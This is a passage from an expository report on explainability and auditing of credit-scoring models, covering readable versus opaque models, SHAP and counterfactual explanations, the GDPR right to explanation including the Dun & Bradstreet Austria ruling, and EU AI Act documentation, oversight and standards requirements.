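Evidence from other fields is mixed. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2025) reports two studies. In one, covering 16 biopharmaceutical tasks, opaque models were more accurate than readable ones, but the difference was limited. The other, in public policy, found no direct trade-off. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) states that simple models often have relatively low accuracy, particularly on complex tasks. *XNNTab* (2025), a readable neural network for tabular data, was more accurate than simpler readable models on nearly all its test datasets and matched opaque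 models on two. Training time can be another drawback of readable models. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets and found that those designed to keep the model small took significantly longer to train.

An auditor can't assume that a readable credit model would be as accurate as an opaque one, but can ask the provider to find out. Rudin proposes banning opaque models from certain high-stakes decisions wherever a readable one performs equally well. A weaker proposal would require organisations that introduce an opaque model to report how accurate readable methods are on the same task. The weaker rule is easier to apply in an audit because nobody has to decide in advance how much accuracy is worth giving up.

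Bordt and colleagues expect readable models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research testing this in adversarial settings.

### Readable language models

Language models are a harder case, because they work with free text instead of a short list of named inputs. In August 2026 the company Guide Labs described a model designed to be partly readable, Steerling-8B, which has 8 billion parameters and was built with 1.35 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of training text. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, explain that a layer just before the output splits the model's internal state into three parts. The score for each possible next token $y$ is then

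$$s_y=w_y\cdot k+w_y\cdot u+w_y\cdot r$$

Here $s_y$ is the score, $k$ combines concepts from a library of more than 33,000 concepts with human-readable labels, $u$ combines concepts that the model learned without labels, $r$ is an unexplained remainder, and $w_y$ holds the output weights for the token. The parts add up exactly to the score, as under completeness, but the split needs no baseline because the model itself adds these parts to produce its output.

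Madsen and colleagues limit their guarantee to specified questions about attribution and do not claim that people can understand the whole model. The equation leaves out how the earlier layers turn text into concepts. After the main training stages, concepts accounted for 87.6 per cent of the output scores by size, but some of those concepts had no labels, so the share a person could read was smaller. The team kept the remainder because removing it reduced the model's capability too much. Labels can also be incomplete. In one of their examples, a concept labelled "sports" also carries hidden information about gender. An auditor looking for sex discrimination could overlook this concept, even though its numerical contribution would be correct.

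Steerling-8B averaged 51.6 per cent on seven benchmarks. Six open models of similar size, which used 2 to 16 times as much computing power in training, averaged between 48.2 and 67.3 per cent. The difference in computing power makes it hard to tell how much the readable design lowered performance. Madsen and colleagues made a cleaner comparison in smaller experiments by training models with and without the concept layer. Across a thousandfold range of computing power, they found that the layer had a small, fixed effect on how performance improved with scale, rather than one that grew. This remains a projection for models much larger than Steerling-8B.

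### Explanations in non-discrimination law

A readable model can still discriminate, and the legal test depends on how groups are treated. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, examined whether post-hoc explanations can meet the definitions in EU non-discrimination law, and concluded that they cannot be the sole means of guaranteeing fair outcomes in high-stakes decisions. Direct discrimination, as El-Sharif (2022) explains in a summary under the same title, occurs when a protected group receives less favourable treatment because of a criterion that refers directly to a prohibited ground, such as ethnic origin. Indirect discrimination occurs when a criterion that looks neutral, such as a postcode, leads to such treatment.

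Both definitions require a comparison between groups, which an explanation of one decision doesn't provide. Suppose a protected group lives in band 1 and everyone else in band 0, and zero, one and two credit lines are equally common in both groups. The lender approves one third of the protected group and two thirds of the others. With all nine cases as the baseline, the postcode's SHAP value for the score is 0 for every member of the protected group.

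El-Sharif adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate the model, that LIME's random sampling makes its results unstable, and that some methods wrongly assume the inputs are independent. For these reasons too, the explanations cannot faithfully show that discrimination is absent. The objection about approximation doesn't apply to formal explanations, but auditors who use them still need to compare groups. A gap in approval rates doesn't settle a case of indirect discrimination either, because EU law lets the lender argue that the criterion is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim.

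### Explanations as a guide to testing

Defenders of explanations can reply that an auditor who can't test everything needs some way to decide what to test. Vale and colleagues accept that explanations are useful in many cases, and El-Sharif singles out their use in model design and development. Rudin also describes a medical neural network that picked up on the word "portable" in X-ray images, although the word identified the equipment and not the patient's illness. Rudin says that even an explained opaque model would have revealed the problem. The audits of decision trees by Yadav and colleagues showed how many fewer queries an auditor can need when explanations guide the testing.

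In the credit example, the SHAP values for the band 0 applicant with two open lines are +0.2 for the postcode and −0.1 for the credit lines, which gives the auditor a reason to vary the postcode while holding the lines at two. Bordt and colleagues allow this, since they accept that an examiner's tests may resemble explanation algorithms as long as the examiner designs and runs them. If such a lead is false, the auditor has wasted a few queries. Using small attributions to decide what to skip is riskier, because an auditor who saw only the chart for the band 1 applicant would have left the postcode untested.

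## The view that an explanation is for the person contesting a decision

Some lawyers and philosophers judge an explanation by what the affected person can do with it. A refused loan applicant may want to know whether the lender made a mistake, or what would have to change for the lender to approve the loan. A proof about the explanation method matters to her only if it helps her find this out. A supervisor's tests of the whole model don't help her much, because they don't show why the lender refused her application.

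Most of the legal argument concerns the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, which has applied since May 2018. Three parts of it matter here:

- Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, legal authorisation and explicit consent. When a contract or consent justifies the decision, the person can still ask for human intervention, give her point of view and contest the outcome.
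- Articles 13 to 15 require the controller, the organisation responsible for the data, to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. Articles 13 and 14 cover notices that the controller must send unprompted, and Article 15 covers requests from the person.
- Recital 71, in the preamble, lists a right "to obtain an explanation of the decision reached" among the safeguards. No other part of the GDPR mentions one, and recitals guide interpretation without creating duties of their own.

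### The dispute over a right to explanation

In 2017 Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi argued in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist* that the GDPR gives people only a limited "right to be informed". They distinguished an explanation of how a system works in general from an explanation of a specific decision. Journalists and researchers were announcing a right to an explanation of a specific decision after the controller has made it, but Article 22 does not list that right among its safeguards.

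The drafting history suggested to Wachter and colleagues that legislators had deliberately left out a binding right to an explanation. The European Parliament had proposed one, the Council had proposed mentioning it only in a recital, and the final text followed the Council. Articles 13 and 14 could not provide this right, because the notices they require must be sent before any decision is made. People can use Article 15 after a decision, but Wachter and colleagues thought that it too covered only the general functioning of the system. They accepted that courts might later read a right to explanation into the "suitable measures" that Article 22 requires.

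Selbst and Powles, in *Meaningful information and the right to explanation*, replied in the same year that Articles 13 to 15 already contain the right, whatever one calls it. They argued that information is meaningful only if it means something to the person concerned, who probably has no technical training. At a minimum, it should help her exercise her rights, for instance by showing whether she has grounds for a discrimination claim. They wanted courts to apply this test flexibly instead of prescribing one type of explanation, so that developers could still use complex models if they found another useful way to explain them.

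They also rejected the distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision. A trained model generally returns the same output for the same input, so a complete explanation of the model also explains every decision. For example, any applicant who has the credit table can look up her own case.

The argument is weaker for partial accounts, which are all most applicants will receive. "We use your postcode and your number of open credit lines" is a true statement about how the lender's model works, but it doesn't explain why the lender refused a particular applicant. Selbst and Powles would answer that a bare list of inputs doesn't explain much about the system either. Both sides agreed that controllers owed people some information about the system's logic, but disagreed about whether it had to be enough to understand an individual decision.

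### Whether the right would help

Edwards and Veale, in *Slave to the Algorithm?*, doubted that a right to explanation was the best remedy, even where it existed. Controllers could invoke trade secrets, a human role in the decision could take it outside Article 22 of the GDPR, and people often don't know that an automated decision has been made. A more basic problem is that the GDPR gives rights to individuals, while the harm typically comes from how a system classifies groups. An applicant refused in postcode band 2 sees only her own refusal, which doesn't show her that the lender approves two thirds of applicants in band 0 and only one third in band 2.

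Edwards and Veale warned of a "transparency fallacy", in which people receive information but no effective remedy. They pointed to the credit industry, where rights to transparency have not necessarily brought fair results. In a follow-up, *Enslaving the Algorithm* (2018), they added that individual rights in privacy law have historically put an unreasonable burden on the average person. They would prefer that systems be built better from the start, and that regulators and civil society groups have the power to review whole systems for accuracy and bias. The GDPR already offers some tools for this, such as mandatory impact assessments and voluntary certification.

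Their position is close to that of Bordt and colleagues, who want examiners to test decisions directly. But a review of the whole system is unlikely to find a single applicant whose file lists the wrong income. She is best placed to notice the error, if somebody tells her that income affected the decision. Edwards and Veale also saw promise in explanations that describe how the model behaves on cases similar to one person's, especially if that person can explore this behavior interactively.

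### Counterfactual explanations

Although Wachter and Mittelstadt had co-written a paper denying that the GDPR contains a right to explanation, they soon proposed a way to give people explanations. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) suggests telling people what would have changed the result. In the paper's example, a bank refuses a loan to an applicant with an income of £30,000 and tells her that it would have approved the loan at £45,000.

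A counterfactual explanation changes the values of some inputs, keeps all the others constant and states the new output. Ideally it makes the smallest change that produces the desired result. If $x$ is the applicant's data, $f$ the model, $y'$ the result she wants and $d$ a measure of the size of a change, the ideal counterfactual is

$$x^{*}=\arg\min_{x'}\,d(x,x')\quad\text{subject to}\quad f(x')=y'$$

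Wachter and colleagues left the choice of the distance measure $d$ open because the right measure depends on the setting. They also thought several different counterfactuals would often be more informative than the single closest one.

"Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box" lists three purposes for explanations: helping people understand a decision, contest it and get a better result next time. Contesting a decision is easier when people know which data to check. The GDPR lets them correct inaccurate data, but the controller doesn't have to tell them which records influenced the decision, and a large file might contain tens of thousands of items. If a counterfactual shows that a higher income would have changed the decision, they can check the income figure first.

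The proposal also places a relatively light burden on the controller, which doesn't have to reveal source code or other people's data. Because models change, the controller must either calculate the counterfactuals when it makes the decision or keep a copy of the model. Wachter and colleagues wanted everyone to have access to the counterfactuals, including people who got what they asked for and people whose cases a human had partly decided. They also suggested that a lender could promise by contract to approve the loan if the applicant met the stated condition within a set time.

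Unlike an attribution, a counterfactual needs no baseline. Anyone who can query the lender's model can test a claim such as "With one open credit line instead of two, we would have approved you" with a single query. Counterfactuals are less reliable as advice. An applicant who changes jobs to earn £45,000 may also have spent less time with her current employer when she reapplies, and the lender may count that against her. A counterfactual can change several inputs together to allow for such links, but only if someone already knows about the links.

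*AI regulation and the right to meaningful explanation. Pt 2* (2024), a philosophy post from Cardiff University, defends this kind of explanation against the charge that a simplified account must be false. A driver can truthfully say that the engine died because she forgot the clutch, while leaving out nearly all the mechanics. An omission makes the explanation wrong only if it leads to the wrong "point of intervention", meaning the change that would have altered the outcome. The post concedes that the best point of intervention varies from person to person. Doubling a down payment may take one phone call for a wealthy buyer and be impossible for most others.

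### The *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment

The main European ruling on the right to explanation is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused a customer, CK, a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency challenged the order in court, citing trade secrecy, and lost in 2019. The agency had told CK that it gave certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the information it sent her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

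The city of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the 2019 decision, found that the agency had already told CK enough. CK challenged that finding in the Vienna Administrative Court, which asked an expert what the agency had to disclose. The expert listed four items as the minimum:

- the personal data used to form each factor in the score, such as date of birth, address and sex
- the mathematical formula behind the score
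- the value that CK received for each factor
- the intervals within which different data receive the same value

The expert also wanted the agency to provide a list of scores calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after CK's, so that she could check this information. In the credit example, the four items would give the applicant in band 2 with two open lines her values of 0.0 and 0.1, the instruction to add them, and the boundaries of each postcode band. She could check the sum, but she wouldn't learn that she would have been approved with one open line unless the formula came with the values for other numbers of credit lines.

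In 2022 the Vienna court referred the case to the Court of Justice, which paused it until it had decided *SCHUFA Holding*, another case about credit scores. In December 2023 the Court held in *SCHUFA* that a credit agency's automated score is an automated decision if the company that receives the score draws strongly on it. The GDPR's rules on automated decisions can therefore apply to the agency even when its customer issues the refusal. The Court did not settle how much the agency must explain, so the Vienna court did not withdraw its questions.

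On 27 February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that Article 15 gives people "a genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism works and of its result. It reasoned that the main purpose of the information is to let people express their view and contest the decision, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons. Selbst and Powles had proposed essentially the same test. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi had correctly observed that Article 22 does not list an explanation among its safeguards, but the Court found the right in Article 15 and used Recital 71 to interpret it.

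The controller must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough. The person must be able to understand which of her personal data the controller used, and the controller must explain the system even if it is complicated. The Court added that the Vienna court could find it sufficient to tell CK how far different data would have led to a different result. That comes close to endorsing counterfactual explanations, although the Court did not use the term and left the assessment to the national judges.

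The words "actually applied" legally require the explanation to be true of the system that made the decision. The agency therefore had to explain how the real assessment reached a result so different from the one it had sent CK. A proof of completeness would not meet this requirement by itself, because the attributions could add up exactly for a model other than the one that scored her.

The Vienna court had worried that a controller could send false information if the recipient could not check it. The Court of Justice did not give CK the right to everything on the expert's list. If a controller believes the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must hand that information to the competent data protection authority or court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. The Court rejected an Austrian rule that generally denied access when trade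 secrets were at stake. An authority that has the formula could also check the explanation against it, though the Court described the handover only as a way to balance competing rights.

### What a true explanation can leave out

The judgment leaves room for a controller to choose which changes to mention. The applicant in band 2 with two open lines scored 0.1, well below the threshold of 0.45. Four changes to a single input are possible:

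| Change | New score | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| One open line instead of two | 0.5 | approved |
| No open lines instead of two | 0.0 | refused |
| Band 0 instead of band 2 | 0.5 | approved |
| Band 1 instead of band 2 | 0.3 | refused |

The lender could truthfully tell her that she would have been approved with one open credit line instead of two, and never mention her postcode. It could also defend that choice. If $d$ counts steps in the table, the credit line gives the closest counterfactual, because going from two lines to one takes one step and going from band 2 to band 0 takes two. If $d$ counts only how many inputs change, the two counterfactuals are equally close. Wachter and colleagues say the choice may also depend on whether a person can change the input, and closing a credit line is easier than moving house.

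This explanation is more useful to an applicant who wants to reapply, but the postcode may matter more to one who wants to contest the decision, because it could be the basis of a claim of indirect discrimination. A single counterfactual can serve one of the purposes that Wachter and colleagues set out while hindering another.

The same omission can occur in every refusal letter the lender sends. All five refused applicants in the table would have been approved with exactly one open line, so the lender could truthfully give each of them that same explanation. Two of the five would also have been approved if they had been in band 0, but a supervisor who read every letter would find no sign that the lender uses postcodes.

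Giving several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, would help only if the lender did not control which ones were given. A complete list is short in this example, but it can be far too long for a letter, as Bordt and colleagues' credit data showed. The applicant has a better argument under the judgment, which requires that she be able to understand which of her data the lender used. A letter that mentions only credit lines probably doesn't meet that requirement, even if its one counterfactual is true.

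Other kinds of explanation would make the postcode harder to hide. With all nine cases as the baseline, her SHAP values are −0.2 for the postcode and −0.1 for the credit lines, so a chart would show the postcode as the larger influence. But it would not show that one line would have been enough, or that moving to band 1 would not have helped. Her formal explanation must contain both inputs, because changing either one can bring approval, but it also doesn't show which change would work.

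In this case the lender could cover everything in two sentences: "We used your postcode band and your number of open credit lines. We would have approved you with one open line instead of two, or in band 0 instead of band 2." A letter about a model with hundreds of inputs could not be this complete. A workable rule might require the lender to name the inputs it used and then answer the applicant's questions about any of them. Wachter and colleagues proposed something similar, an online service where individuals or outside auditors could request counterfactuals.

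### Article 86 of the AI Act

Article 86 of the AI Act adds a separate right to an explanation. The deployer of a high-risk system must give one to the person affected by a decision based on the system's output. The right covers the uses listed in Annex III, including credit scoring, except critical infrastructure. Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* reproduces the article's current text.

| | GDPR, Article 15 | AI Act, Article 86 |
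|---|---|---|
| Who must explain | The controller, which may be a credit agency | The deployer, such as the bank that uses the score |
| Which decisions | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects | Decisions based on a listed high-risk system's output, with similar effects, that the person considers harmful to her health, safety or fundamental rights |
| What they must explain | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | The system's role in the decision-making procedure and the main elements of the decision |

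The main difference is that Article 86 also covers decisions in which a human takes part. If a loan officer looks at the lender's score and refuses the application, the refusal may not count as solely automated under the GDPR, but the applicant can still ask the lender what role the score played. Article 86 applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right, so an applicant refused by software alone would normally rely on the GDPR. If the score comes from an outside agency and the officer draws strongly on it, the applicant may also have a GDPR claim against the agency under *SCHUFA*.

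Article 86 doesn't define "clear and meaningful explanations" or require any particular method. A court might follow the reasoning in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, since the wording is similar, but that judgment interprets a different law. A bank that bought its credit model may find it easier to describe the system's role than the reasons for a score, which it may have to get from the provider.

The penalties for breaching Article 86 are less certain than for many other duties in the Act. Fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of a company's worldwide turnover apply to, among other breaches, those of deployers' duties under Articles 26 and 50, but not Article 86. Member States must still set penalties for any infringement of the Act, so the consequences depend on national law. An applicant who gets no explanation can complain to the market surveillance authority, which must take the complaint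 into account in its work.

Article 86 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, the general date in *Article 113, EU AI Act*. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed only Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, and Article 86 is outside that chapter. The article may have little practical effect yet, because the postponed sections include the rule that classifies systems as high-risk, which will apply to Annex III uses only from December 2027. The amended Act also exempts operators of high-risk systems already on the market before that date, unless the systems later undergo significant design changes. Public authorities' systems must comply by August 2030 in any case.

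Read literally, the exemption covers every credit model now in use, and a private bank that leaves its model unchanged could remain exempt from Article 86 even after 2027. For now, a refused applicant has a stronger claim under the GDPR, provided she can show that the decision, or the score behind it, was solely automated.

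## What documentation under the EU AI Act can show

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before placing the system on the market or putting it into service. The documentation must show that the system meets the Act's requirements and give authorities the information they need to assess this. A supervisor can ask for this documentation, which covers the whole model, whereas a refusal letter covers one decision. A lender that builds its own credit model and puts it into service under its own name is both provider and deployer, so it must write the documentation itself.

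Most of the EU AI Act's requirements on explaining a system are in *Annex IV*, *Article 13* and *Article 14*. Annex IV lists what authorities should find in the technical documentation, Article 13 covers the instructions for deployers, and Article 14 covers the people who oversee the system in use. The current text of all three is on the European Commission's website.

### What the provider must document

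The part of Annex IV closest to an explanation of the model is the design specification, which must cover:

- the general logic of the system and its algorithms
- the key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them, including assumptions about the people the system will assess
- what the system is meant to optimise
- "the relevance of the different parameters"
- the expected output and its quality
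- any trade-offs the provider made in order to comply with the Act

For the nine-case credit model, the lender would have to describe the general logic, which is to add A and B and approve any score of 0.45 or more. It would also have to state what the score is meant to predict, such as repayment or profit, and why it thought postcodes would help.

Annex IV does not define "parameters," which is ambiguous. In machine learning it usually means the numbers a model learns in training, which here would be the six values of A and B. A neural network can have millions of them, and an authority could do little with a statement of how relevant each one is. If the word means inputs, a chart of feature attributions is an obvious way to meet the requirement. That reading is probably the strongest textual basis for putting SHAP values in the file.

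Much of the rest of Annex IV concerns things that attributions don't measure. The provider must describe how it obtained, selected and labelled the training data. It must supply test logs and reports, dated and signed by the people responsible, and the metrics it used to measure accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impacts. The provider must state how accurate the system is for the specific groups it is meant for and explain why its performance metrics are appropriate.

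Under Article 13, the provider must design the system so that deployers can interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions for use must also describe, "where applicable", the system's technical capabilities to provide information relevant to explaining its output. A provider whose system has no explanation tool could read "where applicable" as permission to omit this item, but the design duty has no such qualification. *Recital 72*, in the preamble on artificialintelligenceact.eu, also supports a stricter reading, because it gives the opacity and complexity of some systems as a reason for requiring transparency. The provider of an opaque model therefore needs some way to make its outputs interpretable, but the Act lets the provider choose the method.

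Article 14 requires the provider to enable the people overseeing the system to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output correctly and decide not to use the system. They should also be able to interrupt it, for example with a stop button (*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, 2025). The provider must help them remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely on a system's output automatically or too much. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the legal consequences of naming this bias in the Act and conclude that effective safeguards will require more empirical research on how people work with AI.

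Smaller companies can provide the Annex IV information in a simpler form. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the Digital Omnibus on AI, extended this option from small and medium-sized enterprises to "small mid-caps", companies that have just outgrown that category. The Commission must create a form for both groups, and outside assessors must accept it. The amendment doesn't remove any item from Annex IV, and the documentation must still demonstrate compliance. The form will determine how much a small lender has to write about the relevance of its model's inputs.

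### Completeness, faithfulness and named methods

None of these provisions names SHAP or any other explanation method, requires attributions to add up to the model's output, or sets a test of faithfulness.

Article 13 requires instructions that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". "Complete" here has its everyday meaning, that the instructions leave out nothing the deployer needs. A SHAP chart can satisfy the mathematical guarantee of completeness and still leave the instructions incomplete, for example if the provider never states the baseline.

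The word "correct" comes closer to requiring faithfulness. If the instructions describe a chart as showing why the model refused an applicant, and it doesn't, the instructions are incorrect. An authority could object to this without settling which test of faithfulness is best. But the provider can avoid the objection by claiming only that the values divide the difference between an applicant's score and the average score in the baseline. This claim is correct for any exact SHAP chart, whether or not the values reflect how the model works. The authority would then have to ask whether the claim is enough for a loan officer to interpret the output.

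The compliance scores that Sovrano and colleagues calculated therefore rest on one legal expert's reading of the Act, and another lawyer could reasonably choose different properties. The Act also doesn't favour formal explanations.

### Who checks the file

For most stand-alone high-risk systems, the Act doesn't require anyone outside the company to check the technical documentation before the system goes into use. The European Commission's text of *Article 43* requires providers of the systems in points 2 to 8 of Annex III, which include credit scoring and recruitment, to follow the internal control procedure. According to the steps reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 6 Conformity Assessment Procedure Based on Internal Control*, the provider verifies its own quality management system and then examines its own technical documentation to assess whether the system complies. The person who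 approves a SHAP report may therefore be a close colleague of the person who produced it.

Other systems may need a notified body, an outside organisation that a national authority has designated to assess conformity.

| Type of high-risk system | Who assesses it before use | When the requirements apply |
|---|---|---|
| Annex III, points 2 to 8, such as credit scoring and recruitment | The provider | 2 December 2027 |
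| Biometric systems (Annex III, point 1) | The provider or a notified body, at the provider's choice, if the provider has applied the relevant standards in full; otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| AI safety components in products such as medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own sector's law, often a notified body | 2 August 2028 |

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body examines the quality management system and the technical documentation, and it monitors the quality management system after approving it. The 2026 amendments clarify that adding a high-risk AI component to a product doesn't by itself require the manufacturer to use a notified body. If the product's own law allows self-assessment based on standards, the manufacturer can still choose it, but only if it also applies standards or common specifications that cover all the AI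 Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Common specifications are technical rules that the Commission can adopt itself.

The first independent reader of a credit model's documentation is likely to be the financial supervisor, possibly years after the lender started using the model. Article 74 lets the supervisor access the documentation and the training, validation and testing data remotely, including through a programming interface. Access to source code is more limited, but documentation too vague to test strengthens the case for granting it. A provider that wants to keep its code private therefore has a reason to write documentation specific enough to test.

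Bodies that protect fundamental rights, such as equality authorities, can also obtain the documentation if they need it for their work. Since July 2026 the Act has required them to request it from the market surveillance authority, which must get it from the provider or deployer if necessary. Under *Article 77*, they can ask that authority to organise technical tests of the system if the documents don't show whether someone has breached fundamental rights law. An equality body can therefore pursue a suspicion about postcodes even if the provider's file contains only attributions.

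The Commission's AI Office has a more explicit power to order companies to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". It supervises systems built on a general-purpose AI model if the same company or group developed both, as well as AI in the largest online platforms and search engines. There are some exceptions, including banks' own credit models, which remain under the financial supervisor. The amendment doesn't define "explanations", which could equally mean answers from the company's engineers or the output of an explanation method.

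### Harmonised standards and the presumption of conformity

The Act's requirements are general, and the details will come mainly from harmonised standards. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that these standards translate legal requirements into technical specifications, and that European standards organisations write them at the Commission's request. Once the EU's Official Journal lists a standard, a provider that follows it benefits from a presumption of conformity, which means that authorities assume the system meets the requirements the standard covers unless they have evidence that it does not.

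Harmonised standards are optional, but a provider that doesn't use them must describe in its Annex IV file how it has met the requirements. A proof that SHAP values add up to the difference between the model's output and a baseline can form part of that description. It doesn't create the presumption of conformity that comes with following harmonised standards.

The most relevant drafts belong to a series numbered prEN 18229. In December 2025, the Spanish AI supervisor still listed a single draft on logging, transparency and human oversight in its *Human oversight guideline* (AESIA, 2025), which offers providers practical advice until the standards are ready. The standards committee has since divided the subjects among three drafts:

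- Part 1 now covers only logging. iTeh Standards' *prEN 18229-1* gives 28 May 2026 as the date it went out for public comment.
- Part 2 covers transparency. The German electrical engineering association still described it as a draft in November, in VDE's *Transparency requirements for high‑risk AI systems* (2026).
- Part 3 covers human oversight. The German standards institute published it for comment in August, as DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), and DIN accepted comments until 7 October.

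Part 2 is the natural place for rules on explanations. The short abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* lists terminology, requirements and guidance on transparency for providers in any sector, but doesn't mention explainability. VDE links the two subjects through an international definition of explainability as the "level of understanding how the AI-based system came up with a given result". That definition concerns what a person understands and includes no procedure for checking an explanation against the model.

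The table of contents of Part 3 is more specific and lists clauses on awareness of automation bias, testing for automation bias, support for interpreting outputs and training material. Together these clauses take up at most two of the document's about 30 pages. No heading mentions completeness, faithfulness or a particular explanation method. The clause on testing could matter a great deal for SHAP charts, because it might lead providers to check whether loan officers rely too much on the model when they see such a chart.

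*ISO/IEC TS 6254:2025* (iTeh Standards, 2025), an international technical specification, deals directly with explainability. It covers techniques for explaining single decisions and whole models, components that people can read without a separate explanation, and methods for evaluating explanations. A provider can cite it in the Annex IV file, which has a place for other technical specifications. But following it brings no presumption of conformity, because it is not a harmonised European standard.

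Gaps in the drafts may persist in the published standards. In October 2025, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC announced a temporary fast track (*Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, 2025). If the public comment stage ends with a positive result, they can skip the formal vote and leave the comments for the next version. If they do this for the transparency draft, a request to add a test of faithfulness would have to wait until then.

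### The timetable after the Digital Omnibus

The European Union postponed the requirements for stand-alone high-risk systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and set 2 August 2028 as the date for AI embedded in products. According to the amending regulation, the main reasons were late standards and guidance and delays in setting up national authorities. For machinery, the Commission must instead add equivalent AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

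The exemption for systems already on the market applies to a type and model of system, so a provider that lawfully sold one unit before the deadline can keep selling identical units afterwards without meeting the new requirements. A supervisor who examines an older credit model in 2028 may therefore find no Annex IV file, and would have to rely on banking or data protection law to get information about the model.

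### A SHAP report in the file

Suppose the lender adds a SHAP report to its Annex IV file. The report contains a chart for each of the nine cases and a summary of the model, which gives the average size of each input's SHAP value, ignoring plus and minus signs. With all nine cases as the baseline, the averages are

$$\text{postcode}=\frac{0.2+0+0.2}{3}\approx 0.13,\qquad \text{credit lines}=\frac{0.2+0.3+0.1}{3}=0.20$$

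The summary shows that the model uses postcodes, but the chart for a band 1 applicant does not show this. If "parameters" means inputs, the summary is useful evidence of their relevance. The charts also help with Article 13 if loan officers can see them when they use the system. The appliedAI Institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, a guide for engineers, also links explanation techniques to Article 13's rules on transparent operation and on information for explaining outputs.

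An auditor can learn little about the lender's decisions from the report, though, because the attributions explain only the scores. If the lender lowered its threshold from 0.45 to 0.35, it would approve everyone in band 0, up from two thirds, but still only one third of each of the other bands. The gap in approval rates between neighbourhoods would double, but every number in the SHAP report would stay the same.

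The supervisor would have to ask for more under nearly every heading.

| What the Act requires | What the SHAP report contributes | What the supervisor still needs |
|---|---|---|
| Relevance of parameters | The size of each input's contribution to the score | The baseline, the treatment of missing inputs, the algorithm and the model version |
| General logic | Which inputs raise or lower the score | The scoring formula and the approval threshold |
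| Design choices and aim | Nothing | Design records and the outcome the lender trained the model to predict |
| Accuracy, including for groups | Nothing | Signed test reports and repayment records |
| Discriminatory impacts | A reason to investigate postcodes | Approval rates by group and tests that vary the postcode |
| Interpretation by deployers | A tool for loan officers | Instructions on what the values mean and evidence that officers read them correctly |
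| Awareness of automation bias | Nothing | Training material and results of tests with staff |

A SHAP report doesn't show the model's design aim, though readers can mistake its ranking of inputs for a statement of what the lender was trying to achieve. A model trained to predict repayment and one trained to predict profit could give the same nine scores, and their SHAP reports would then be identical. Formal explanations would fill one of the gaps by taking the threshold into account, but they wouldn't help document accuracy, the design aim or the behaviour of loan officers.

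Even with all this material, the supervisor would have to use judgement about discrimination, because the Act requires the lender to document potentially discriminatory impacts but gives no specific guidance on how much unequal treatment is unacceptable.

### What would settle the doubtful points

The Commission must issue guidelines on how to apply Articles 8 to 15, which include the rules on documentation, transparency and oversight. The guidelines could clarify whether "parameters" means inputs and whether a provider can rely on the words "where applicable" to supply an opaque model with no explanation tool. The 2026 amendments set no deadline for this part of the guidelines, although, according to the preamble, supporting measures should be ready in time. The guidelines will not bind courts, and only the Court of Justice can give a final interpretation of the Act.

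The final text of the transparency standard is likely to matter more for faithfulness. Harmonised standards normally include an annex listing the legal requirements they cover, and the draft on human oversight already has one. If the transparency standard's annex lists Article 13 but the standard doesn't require any check that explanations match the model, a provider could follow the standard and gain the presumption of conformity without making that check. A supervisor that doubted the SHAP report would then have to produce its own evidence to the contrary.

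## Whether completeness reveals how a model behaves

A SHAP chart can add up exactly and still lead a reader to false conclusions about the model. In the credit example, the band 1 applicant with one open line scores 0.7, and her attributions are 0 for the postcode and +0.3 for the credit line. Her postcode does affect her score, which would be 0.9 in band 0 and 0.5 in band 2, but a reader might take the 0 to mean that it doesn't. A second credit line would lower her score by 0.4, to 0.3, and the lender would refuse her, yet a reader might take the +0.3 to mean that more lines would help.

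Both attributions are correct as comparisons of the applicant with the average of all nine cases, but the reader wanted a comparison with someone who differs from her in only one respect.

The table illustrates these errors but doesn't prove that they are common or that a more careful reader couldn't avoid them. Bilodeau and colleagues proved a general result about what any reader can learn from complete and linear attributions.

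### Reading an attribution as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues imagine a user who has a question about one input near one case. She starts from a null hypothesis, for instance that small changes to the input leave the output the same, and an alternative, for instance that they change it. She sees only the attributions and applies some rule to decide whether to reject the null hypothesis. The rule can be anything, such as "reject if the attribution is above 0.1", and it can include an element of chance. Two numbers measure how good it is:

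- Specificity is the probability that she keeps the null hypothesis when it is true.
- Sensitivity is the probability that she rejects it when the alternative is true.

Each number is for the model on which the rule does worst. For every complete and linear method, and every rule, the theorem states that

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity}$$

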